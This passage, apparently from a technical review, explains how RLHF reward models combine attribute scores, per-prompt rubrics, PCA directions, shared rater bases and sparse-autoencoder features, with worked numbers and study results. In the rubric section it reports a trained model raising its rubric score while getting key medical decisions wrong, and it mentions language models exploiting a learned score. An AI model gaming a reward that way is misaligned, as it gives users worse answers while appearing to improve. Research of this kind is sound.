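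The attributes then serve as the features in Bradley-Terry regression. If $a_i$ is the list of output $i$'s attribute scores, the output's overall score is $r_i=w\cdot a_i$, where $w$ contains one weight per attribute. With 10 attributes, there are 10 weights to fit, while a linear head on an embedding of 4,096 numbers has 4,096. When $d$ weights are fitted to $n$ comparisons, the typical error in the score gap between evenly matched answers is about $2\sqrt{d/n}$. Reducing this error to 0.2 points takes 1,000 comparisons with 10 weights and about 410,000 with 4,096, more than twice as many as HH-RLHF contains.

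In exchange, the method needs attribute scores for every output, including new ones. If 10 linear heads compute these scores from the embedding, they have 40,960 weights, which must be trained on outputs that someone has rated on each attribute. The total number of trained weights therefore rises tenfold, although few of them are learned from comparisons.

Let the matrix $A$ hold the weights of the 10 heads. Then $r=w\cdot(Ax)=(A^\top w)\cdot x$, so the reward is still a linear head on the embedding. Training on the ratings fixes 10 directions among the 4,096 dimensions, and the comparisons are used only to learn how to combine them. An ordinary linear head could also produce any score this design can, given enough comparisons.

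### Attribute heads and a gate

An early large version was ArmoRM, one of the two reward models that Nadaf examined. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) described it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on comparisons, added 19 linear heads, and trained the heads on about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets. Human annotators rated some examples and GPT-4 rated others. No dataset covers all 19 attributes, so training ignored the missing ratings.

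Ratings keep information that comparisons lose. Wang and colleagues point out that a pair rated 1 and 5 gives the same comparison label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid, since safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a harmful answer and hardly at all when the user wants help with mathematics. ArmoRM therefore uses a small network, called a gate, to turn the prompt's embedding into 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. They trained the gate on about a million comparisons and kept everything else frozen.

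The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, so its parameters number

$$4096\times1024+2\times1024^2+1024\times19+\text{biases}\approx 6.3\text{ million}.$$

That is about six parameters per comparison, whereas fixed weights would have needed 19 parameters in total. ArmoRM's weights therefore adapt to the prompt, but learning them loses the reduction in comparisons that fixed weights would allow.

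ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its frozen layers. The largest gains were in hard chat, from 65.1 to 76.8, and in reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. But ArmoRM was trained on far more data, and Wang and colleagues did not test 19 fixed weights or an ordinary head trained on the same comparisons. The result therefore doesn't show how much the attributes contributed.

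### Attributes from a prompted language model

A developer without ratings can ask a language model for them. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote a separate prompt for each of 13 attributes, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness. They added response length as a 14th feature and fitted the weights by logistic regression on score differences, with a penalty to suppress unimportant attributes.

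They tested how much the result depended on which comparisons they used. They fitted two models on separate sets of comparisons, used one to select the best of up to 256 responses, and checked whether the other gave that response a similar score. The attribute models agreed reliably once each was fitted on more than about 500 comparisons. Conventional reward models, fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter language model, agreed poorly, especially on small datasets.

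Agreement between two models shows that chance in the data has little influence, but both could still be wrong in the same way. Go and colleagues therefore had another language model, Claude 2, compare the response selected as the best of 16 with a randomly chosen one. The table shows how often the selected response won. SHP is a collection of answers to questions posted online.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
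|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 3 billion parameters | 59% | 56% |
| Attributes scored by the same 3-billion-parameter model | 74% | 58% |
| Attributes scored by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |

On HH-RLHF, scoring attributes helped a lot, even with the same underlying language model. On SHP, the difference between the first two rows is smaller than the standard errors. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial.

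Part of this success came from the choice of attributes. One of the 13 was helpfulness, the quality on which both datasets compare responses, and it received the largest weight with GPT-3.5. The scores therefore already captured much of the preference before any comparisons were used. Scoring also takes many calls to a language model, since 13 prompts for each of 256 responses add up to 3,328 calls for one question. Go and colleagues stopped at 16 responses per question when GPT-3.5 did the scoring.

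Prompted models can also misjudge attributes. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) asked experts whether the questions in peer reviews showed effort, cited evidence and engaged with the paper. GPT-5 matched 53% of the experts' yes-or-no labels. Small heads trained on top of a frozen language model matched 72%, using data from a study of only 572 question-paper pairs. The overall score is the sum of the three predicted labels, so it needs no comparisons. But the experts had to read each paper in full, and the accuracies measure agreement on the three labels, not on which question people would prefer overall.

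### A rubric for each prompt

The attributes so far apply to any prompt. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is

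$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A response that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one gets $1.3/2.0=0.65$.

This requires no comparisons, but the work shifts to producing the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained language models with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 health conversations. In the rubric versions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum.

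| What the judge received during training | Score |
|---|---|
| No rubric and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, so the method depends on having a good answer to each training prompt. A generic list of criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required.

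Comparisons can still help create a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a generator that is trained on human preferences and writes an average of 13.3 weighted criteria per query. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) uses preference data to select a small set of written criteria, which replaces learned numerical weights.

Weights chosen by hand may not have the intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose score for a criterion is the log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". If satisfying criterion $k$ raises that score by $\Delta_k$ on average, a criterion assigned weight $w_k$ has a real weight of $w_k\Delta_k$. For one judge, $\Delta_k$ had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 9.3 across criteria. With equal assigned weights, a criterion whose $\Delta_k$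 was one standard deviation above the mean therefore counted about 2.5 times as much as one whose $\Delta_k$ was one standard deviation below.

Rescaling every criterion to the same $\Delta_k$ reduced the share of response groups that this judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small $\Delta_k$ magnifies that criterion's noise. Weights learned from labelled data improved the ranking in nine of ten settings, mostly by less than 2 percentage points. The benchmark's official weights made it worse in four. Fan and colleagues caution that learned weights are prone to overfitting.

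### Training both kinds of head together

Attribute ratings can also improve a reward model that never uses the attributes in its final score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two heads on one language model. One head, with weights $w_S$, gives an overall score and learns from comparisons. The other, with weights $W_M$, predicts a list of attribute ratings $y$. With $f(i)$ for the embedding of output $i$, training minimises

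$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S\cdot(f(\text{winner})-f(\text{loser}))\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^\top f(i)-y_i\big\|^2 .$$

Training adjusts the language model as well as the heads, so the ratings and comparisons both affect the embedding. The rated outputs don't have to be the ones that annotators compared.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training each head improves the other. Predicting ratings makes the embedding represent distinctions that a win or loss alone doesn't reveal. Comparisons, which are easier to collect, help place outputs correctly when ratings are scarce. They prove that joint training lowers the large-sample error of both heads, essentially because each dataset adds information about the shared parameters. They assume in the proof that the same parameters are right for both tasks.

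A second theorem states that the average attribute score is at least $c\,r_S-\varepsilon$, where $r_S$ is the overall score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. They conclude that a high overall score guarantees respectable attribute scores. But they also assume that embeddings have limited size, so the inequality always holds for a large enough $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, so the experiments are better evidence.

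The next table shows average RewardBench scores for the overall head, with Gemma 2B as the language model.

| Comparisons | Rated outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | none | 68.2 |
| 400,000 | 240,000 | 72.8 |
| 40,000 | none | 64.2 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 71.0 |

The model in the last row did better than the one in the first, with 20,000 rated outputs in place of 360,000 comparisons. This is the most direct evidence that attribute labels can reduce the number of comparisons needed. The evidence is limited because most of the gain at 40,000 comparisons came from the safety questions, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.1%, and because Zhang and colleagues took the comparison-only figures from an earlier paper. The best method in that earlier paper, which also trains the reward model to generate text, reached 69.5 with 40,000 comparisons and no ratings.

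Training with comparisons improved the attribute head too. With the smaller datasets, the average of its ratings scored 65.4, up from 55.8 without comparisons. With Mistral 7B as the language model, the score rose from 66.0 to 79.9.

Zhang and colleagues also added a gate like ArmoRM's. With this gate, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, about the same as the 88.8 of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's 90.4 on the four main categories with 20,000 rated outputs and 80,000 comparisons, a sixteenth of ArmoRM's data. This version started from a newer language model and used different comparisons, so joint training may not explain all of the reduction in data.

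### Missing and overlapping attributes

A short list of attributes can omit something people care about. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being clear and 2 points for being safe, but the developer measures only clarity. Half of all answers are clear and half are safe, independently of each other. When only one of two answers is clear, it wins 67% of the time, because differences in safety partly hide the effect of clarity.

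As comparisons accumulate, the weight on clarity settles at $\ln(0.671/0.329)\approx0.71$ instead of 1, so more data doesn't correct the error. If the clear answer is unsafe and the unclear one is safe, the model still gives the clear one a 67% chance of being preferred, although its true chance is 27%.

Hand-written lists of attributes seem to leave some out. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that features an algorithm finds without being given their names perform as well as the attributes of Go and colleagues when there are equally many of each, and better when more features are used.

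Adding attributes raises a different difficulty, because many of them measure nearly the same thing. Take two attributes on the same scale whose differences between answers have correlation $\rho$. With $n$ comparisons of evenly matched answers, the standard error of each weight is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

With 500 comparisons, the standard error of each weight is 0.09 when $\rho=0$ and 0.29 when $\rho=0.95$. In the second case, the sum of the two weights still has a standard error of 0.09, so the data give a good estimate of the sum but not of each weight separately. This is harmless for most pairs, but it matters when one attribute is high and the other is low, as with a long answer that is unhelpful.

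ArmoRM has overlap of this kind. Nadaf compared the directions of four qualities inside it and found cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Wang and colleagues had noticed that most of the attributes rose with verbosity. A gate without negative weights cannot subtract verbosity, so they corrected each attribute score beforehand:

$$a_k' = a_k-\lambda_k\,a_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

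They chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. This takes only one number per attribute, but it also penalises answers that are longer because they are more complete.

Overlap is a problem for rubrics too, and *CDRRM* (2026) criticises earlier rubric generators for producing redundant criteria. When a developer sets the weights by hand, two criteria that describe the same merit count it twice.

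### Brevity that counts only when the answer is correct

Even a complete list of independent attributes can fail if the score is a weighted sum. Suppose people value brevity only in correct answers, since a short wrong answer is no better than a long wrong one. Four answers to the same question then have these scores:

| Answer | True score | Best weighted sum | With an interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
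| Correct and brief | 3 | 2.47 | 3 |
| Correct and long | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong and brief | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Annotators prefer the brief answer 73% of the time when both are correct and 50% of the time when both are wrong. In a weighted sum, the brief and long answers differ in score by the weight on brevity, which is the same in both cases. If annotators judge the two kinds of pair equally often, the fitted model predicts the average rate of 62% for both, which gives a brevity weight of 0.47. (Comparisons between the two long answers determine the weight of 2 on correctness.) The model then rewards brevity in wrong answers and undervalues it in correct ones, however many comparisons it receives.

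A sum also lets minor merits make up for a serious fault. Earlier, correctness had a weight of 2.94, and politeness and concision had weights of 0.99 each. If good formatting also had a weight of 0.99, a wrong answer with all three merits would score 2.97, more than the 2.94 for a correct answer with none of them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such an effect in medical advice. Training a 4-billion-parameter language model on summed rubric criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate doctor-written criteria that check whether the answer gets the key decision right. The researchers also edited 300 answers from the untrained model to test how specific changes affected the reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.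 A later section covers how language models exploit a learned score.

The proposed remedy is to group criteria that belong together and give credit only if the answer meets all of them. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. The full method, which also lists failures that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric. That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model rather than doctors judged the answers.

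### What more flexible weights cost

Requiring two criteria together amounts to multiplying their 0-or-1 scores. A reward model can learn how much such a product should count if the score includes an interaction term:

$$r=w_1\,\text{correct}+w_2\,\text{brief}+w_3\,(\text{correct}\times\text{brief}).$$

In the brevity example, the weights 2, 0 and 1 reproduce the true scores exactly. One extra weight is enough there, but a developer who doesn't know which attributes interact has to include one for every pair, which adds 45 weights when there are 10 attributes.

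Prompt-dependent weights do not solve the brevity problem. All four answers respond to the same prompt, so they receive the same weights, and the score is again a weighted sum. These weights help when an attribute's importance depends on the prompt, as with safety, but here the importance of brevity depends on the answer.

A residual head is a more general repair, which adds a linear head on the embedding to the attribute score:

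$$r = w\cdot a+u\cdot x.$$

The residual can supply a missing attribute if the embedding represents it, and it can express the brevity rule if the embedding has a feature for answers that are both correct and brief. If the attribute scores are linear in the embedding, a change in $u$ can offset any change in $w$. A penalty on $u$ determines how the reward is split between the two by keeping the residual small unless the comparisons consistently contradict the attributes.

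The table below compares the options for 10 attributes and an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The last column uses the rule $2\sqrt{d/n}=0.2$, which assumes fitting without regularisation and is only a rough guide for the linear gate.

| Score | Weights learned from comparisons | Comparisons for a typical error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 10 | 1,000 |
| Fixed weights and all pairwise interactions | 55 | 5,500 |
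| Fixed weights and a residual head | 4,106 | 410,600 |
| Prompt-dependent weights, linear gate | 40,960 | 4.1 million |
| Prompt-dependent weights, gate like ArmoRM's | 6.3 million | rule does not apply |

The linear gate needs ten times as many weights as an ordinary linear head with no attributes. Adding interactions between attributes preserves most of the reduction in data but can't capture a missing attribute. A residual head might capture one, but without regularisation it needs slightly more comparisons than the ordinary head.

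## Can useful attributes be found in the comparisons themselves?

Several research groups have looked for attributes in the data instead of listing them by hand. They extract a limited number of directions from the embeddings, use each direction as a scoring head, and learn from comparisons how to combine the heads. The directions are unlabeled, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one measures.

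### Principal components of the differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used it to build what they call Decomposed Reward Models:

1. Compute the embeddings of both outputs in every comparison with a frozen model.
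2. Subtract the rejected output's embedding from the preferred one's, which gives one difference $z$ per comparison.
3. Find the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
4. Use each direction as a linear head. PCA leaves the sign of a direction open, so it may have to be reversed.

An embedding of 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 heads. The researchers extracted these heads from 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. They tested the first 100 heads on RewardBench and on RPR, a benchmark of preferences that depend on context. The table gives accuracies for features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, with the heads numbered from 0.

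| Attribute | One trained head | Best of the 100 heads | Which head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 94.4% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Hard chat | 46.7% | 66.0% | 3 |
| Reasoning | 75.9% | 82.1% | 32 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |

Picking the best head on the test data inflates these figures. The last four categories have just over 80 comparisons each, so the best of 100 heads guessing at random, with either sign allowed, would reach about 65%. Most of the results are well above that. But head 9 did best on both humour and user-friendliness, so neither name fits it exactly. With features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, other heads did best on both.

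PCA also makes almost no use of the annotators' choices. Swapping the winner and the loser turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^\top$ and therefore $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ unchanged. Suppose two answers always differ by 3 units in length and 1 unit in correctness, the correct one is longer half the time, and people always choose it. Then $z$ is $(3,1)$ or $(-3,1)$ equally often, and the first principal component is length, even though length doesn't affect the choices. If we centre the differences first, as PCA normally does, correctness has no variance and comes last.

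Luo and colleagues offer a derivation that links PCA to preference learning, while cautioning that the link is only approximate. For small score gaps they replace $1-\sigma(x)$ with $\tfrac12+cx$ and conclude that the fitted head is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which is a principal component. But $c$ is $-\tfrac14$, and with a negative $c$ and centred differences the only solution is $w=0$. Keeping the average difference $m$ gives

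$$w\approx 2\,(\Sigma+8\lambda I)^{-1}m,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty. In the example, $m=(0,1)$ and the head correctly measures only correctness. The labels enter through $m$, which centring removes.

The method may work in practice because its features came from models already trained on preferences. Such training could make the embeddings vary more along the direction that determines the score. Consistent with this, head 0 alone matched the trained head's overall accuracy on RewardBench.

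### Adapting to a new user with five comparisons

The main use of these heads is personalisation. For a new user, the method measures the loss of each of 100 heads on a few of that user's comparisons and gives more weight to heads with a lower loss. The test used each benchmark category in place of a real user, with 5 comparisons per category on RPR and 15 on RewardBench. The next table shows the average accuracy.

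| Heads | RPR, Gemma 2B | RPR, Llama 8B | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| 100 random heads, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

The principal components did best throughout, but on RPR with the Gemma model, random directions achieved almost three quarters of the improvement. Most of the improvement there therefore came from choosing among many heads using examples from the category, which the trained head did not have.

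### A basis shared among raters

Records of who made each comparison contain information that pooled data lack. If some raters consistently reward brevity and others punish it, their disagreement reveals an attribute that an average would hide. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fit a reward model of the form

$$r_u(i)=w_u\cdot(Ax_i)$$

for rater $u$ and output $i$. The matrix $A$ holds a few basis directions that all raters share, and $w_u$ holds one weight per direction. This is the formula for named attributes, except that the comparisons determine $A$ and each rater has separate weights. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1.

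With 1,000 raters, an embedding of 4,096 numbers and 10 basis directions, the model has

$$10\times4096+1000\times10=50{,}960$$

parameters, while a separate linear head for each rater would take 4,096,000. For a new rater the basis stays fixed, and only 10 weights remain to be learned. Even those are hard to estimate from one person's judgements. By the rule $2\sqrt{d/n}$, 10 weights and 100 comparisons give a typical error of 0.63 points in the score gap between evenly matched answers. Personal weights therefore help only if the rater's score gaps differ from the average rater's by more than about that much, or if regularisation holds the weights back.

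Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single head shared by all raters and with two other personalised methods. VPL uses a network to turn a rater's comparisons into a code that the reward model takes as an extra input, and PAL describes each rater as a mixture of prototypes. The table gives the published accuracies on new comparisons, first for raters in the training data and then for new raters.

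| Method | Simulated raters | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 78.4 / 76.1 | 56.3 / 57.3 | 58.8 / 57.3 |
| One retrained head | 86.3 / 86.4 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 64.0 / 61.0 |
| VPL | 86.4 / 86.5 | 63.4 / 62.7 | 64.6 / 58.2 |
| PAL | 85.0 / 86.5 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 70.8 / 59.0 |
| LoRe | 94.3 / 93.3 | 66.2 / 66.7 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

The simulation suits LoRe unusually well because it has the structure LoRe assumes. Each simulated rater's true score is a weighted average of the scores from 10 existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The summary comparisons come from 40 paid workers. The researchers held back half of these workers as new raters, with 50 comparisons each. PRISM records conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries. New raters in PRISM supplied fewer than four comparisons on average, so an accuracy of 71%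 would be remarkable.

That figure is unreliable because of an error in LoRe's released code, which Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so every rejected response reached the language model with stray brackets and quotation marks. A head could pick the winner from the punctuation, in both the training and test data. Fixing the error lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues say the bug explains the inflated published accuracies, citing private correspondence with LoRe's researchers. They did not rerun the experiments with simulated raters or Reddit summaries.

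### Sharing half of an adapter

Raters can also share part of a low-rank adapter, the product $BA$ that corrects a weight matrix inside the language model. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives all raters the same $B$ and each rater $u$ a separate $A_u$. The columns of $B$ determine which corrections are possible, and $A_u$ determines how much of each column to add for a given input.

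This saves far fewer parameters than a shared basis of heads does. At the rank of 32 that Liu and colleagues used, each half of an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 entries. A thousand raters would need 131 million parameters for that one matrix, about half as many as with separate adapters. Liu and colleagues prove that the method needs fewer comparisons than separate adapters, but that it introduces a bias, which grows as more of the raters' differences fall outside the shared directions.

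They tested it on the five most active annotators of the Reddit summaries, with 5,373 training comparisons from each. With Llama 3 8B, the best version predicted 74.65% of new judgements, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. With 6,190 test comparisons, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.8 points if the two methods' errors were independent. The experiment included no new raters, and few chatbot users will ever make as many comparisons as these annotators did.

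### Separating the population from the individual

A personalised model can beat a pretrained one without learning anything about individuals, because retraining on a new dataset may improve the average score for everyone. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to tell the two apart. They split each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation:

$$r_u(i)=x_i\cdot V(\bar w+\delta_u).$$

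The columns of $V$ are the basis directions, $V\bar w$ is the population direction, and $\delta_u$ is rater $u$'s deviation. Separate ridge penalties limit the two parts. The weights can be negative, so one rater can penalise a direction that another rewards. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training shows how much personalisation contributed.

A result of zero could mean that the raters don't differ or that the method can't detect their differences. To check the method, Eldagla and colleagues planted differences of known direction. They created 60 artificial raters who liked and disliked various combinations of 10 concepts and all judged answers from the same pool. Some raters disagreed about which answer was better on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one run, each rater's own recovered direction predicted 91% of held-out judgements, compared with 52% for a single direction shared by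 all raters. Across four runs, a rater's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's.

They also planted a preference in the real PRISM embeddings, with opposite signs for two groups of raters. At 15 comparisons per rater, test accuracy was 54% without the planted preference and 83% with a moderately strong one.

For the real raters in PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from five countries, however, a rater's own direction predicted no better than another rater's. On Community Alignment, the full model beat the pretrained reward model by 3 percentage points, and removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Dropping the penalty on the deviations did not help, nor did restricting the test to raters with at least 250 comparisons. LoRe, run on the same corrected data, fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but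 correctly predicted only 61% of new ones, 3 points below the pretrained model.

For 60 new raters from Community Alignment, learning a personal deviation was slightly worse than using the population direction unchanged:

| Comparisons from the new rater | Pretrained reward model | Population direction | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
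| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

These results don't show that people have the same preferences. The artificial raters had strong, consistent tastes and never judged pairs they were nearly indifferent about, so weaker tastes could go undetected. The frozen embedding also came from a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, so it may poorly represent what people disagree about. Personal parameters seemed to help for the five Reddit annotators, perhaps because adapters can change the embedding or because those annotators supplied over 20 times as many comparisons as the median Community Alignment rater.

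### Rewriting an embedding as a few active features

A sparse autoencoder finds attributes without any comparisons. It is a small network that turns an embedding into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding $x$ from the few that remain:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j\,d_j.$$

The activation $a_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present, $d_j$ is that feature's direction in the embedding space, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces reconstruction error while keeping most activations at zero, either by penalising their total size (an L1 penalty) or by discarding all but the largest. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one recognisable idea.

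Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on such features. They trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, using embeddings from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. The autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any output. They discarded the layers above the middle and attached a linear head to the features, so the score is a sum of at most 192 terms, and anyone can list which features raised or lowered it.

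SARM's head has 16 times as many weights as an ordinary linear head, and there were only about 80,000 comparisons to train it on. Its developers also trained the lower half of the language model on the same comparisons. They report that SARM outperforms conventional reward models without needing the attribute ratings that ArmoRM required.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) aimed to manage with few labels. They started from publicly available autoencoders and counted how often each feature was active in preferred and in rejected answers. They kept the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. A small network takes as input the inner products of an output's embedding with these 256 features' directions. It has one hidden layer of 512 units and about 132,000 parameters.

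They trained this network, and several reward models fine-tuned with adapters, on 1,000 comparisons per task. With Gemma 2 9B, SparseRM was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets, with less than 1% of their trainable parameters. But each model was trained for one narrow task, and 1,000 comparisons may not be enough to identify the right 256 features for general conversation. If 16,000 features had nothing to do with preference and each was active in 10% of answers, the rates at which the top 128 were active would still differ by at least 3 percentage points between preferred and rejected answers by chance.

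### Different directions, identical scores

The basis directions of a shared-basis model do not have a unique meaning. Multiplying $V$ by any invertible matrix $R$, and every rater's weights by $R^{-1}$, leaves each score unchanged because

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w)=Vw.$$

Suppose a basis has one direction for politeness and one for concision, and a rater gives them weights 2 and 1. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees gives one direction for "polite and concise" and another for "polite but wordy". The rater's weights become 2.12 and 0.71, but every score stays the same, so no number of comparisons can show which pair of names is right. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of $R$ can give a basis direction any similarity to a concept. They therefore interpret only $V\bar w$ and $V(\bar w+\delta_u)$, which do not depend on $R$.

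LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out some sets of basis directions but still leaves more than one. The basis directions are then the corners of a shape that contains every rater's direction, and a slightly larger shape would contain them too. PCA picks one set by convention, requiring its directions to be at right angles and in order of variance. But the attributes people care about may not be at right angles, and PCA's directions change if we rescale the embedding.

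Sparsity gives a better reason to prefer one basis. If every answer is either a joke or a proof, then with one feature for jokes and another for proofs, only one is active per answer. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both active for every answer, so training a sparse autoencoder would favor the unrotated features. This shows only that they describe the text with fewer active features, and they may not match the reasons behind people's choices.

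### Checking a name

Even with a fixed basis, the fitted direction can be unstable. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 raters in half and fitted a population direction to each half. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, yet their scores correlated at 0.92 and they predicted new judgements almost equally well.

This can happen because embeddings vary far more in some directions than others. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1. The weight vectors $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$ have a cosine similarity of $-0.92$, but their scores have a correlation of $(100-25)/(100+25)=0.6$. A name based on the angle between vectors can therefore misdescribe what drives the scores.

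The population direction is also hard to name. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one concept, such as fluency, and took the average embedding difference as the concept's direction. The population direction was closer to 7 of 11 concepts than chance would explain. The closest concept was confidence, with a cosine similarity of 0.077, which accounts for only 0.6% of the population direction's squared length. When a second language model wrote examples for six concepts from the same prompts, the two models' directions for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.67. For repetition, the similarity was negative, so the two directions were partly opposed. The researchers recommend averaging over several language models, or at least reporting which one wrote the examples.

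They also checked whether the procedure would identify concepts even when the labels were random. When they reversed each comparison's label with probability one half and refitted the model, accuracy dropped to chance and no concept stood out.

Researchers usually interpret a sparse feature by showing a language model the passages that activate it and asking for a description. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which described one feature with a positive weight as technical and analytical content, such as calculations and programming. Such a description summarises when the feature is active, but doesn't establish why people preferred those answers. They may have preferred them for being correct, and correct solutions may contain more calculations. The description may also not fit the quantity SparseRM uses, because an inner product with a feature's direction can be large even when the feature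 is inactive.

Editing the weights is a more direct test. In SARM, raising the weight of feature $j$ by $\Delta$ changes an output's score by exactly $a_j\Delta$, so outputs without the feature keep their scores by construction. The test is therefore whether the outputs that change are the ones the feature's name describes. Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of a group of safety features and found that scores shifted a lot on the target data and little elsewhere. This supports the name "safety" for the group, though not for each feature in it.

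*SAFER* (2025) describes a way to test a reward model's features by changing its training data. The method rates the features for relevance to safety, keeps the highest rated, and uses them to choose which comparisons to corrupt or clean up. If the features are named correctly, corrupting the selected comparisons should damage the model's judgement of safety much more than corrupting the same number at random, and should leave its judgement of other qualities largely intact.

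## Which forms of regularisation limit overfitting?

Corrupted comparisons can damage a reward model because training fits every label, including the wrong ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use an example with three options, each with its own score, to show how much harm one wrong label can do. Option 1 has a true score of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true scores of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3.

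Option 1 wins each comparison with probability 0.73. Over 1,000 comparisons, its share of wins will be close to that, so the estimated gap between options 1 and 2 is accurate. But option 3 has only one comparison, so Ford's condition fails. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, in which case maximum likelihood sends its score to infinity. A system that picks the highest score will then choose option 3 and get a true score of 0 instead of 1. If option 3 loses, its score goes to minus infinity. The system then makes the right choice, but the model predicts that option 3 will never win, when its true chance is 27%.

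A larger dataset doesn't remove the problem if some options still appear in very few comparisons. Zhu and colleagues consider $n$ comparisons, each with a $1/n$ chance of involving option 3. For any $n$ above 500, there is at least a 9% chance that option 3 appears exactly once and wins, which makes the expected loss on new comparisons arbitrarily large.

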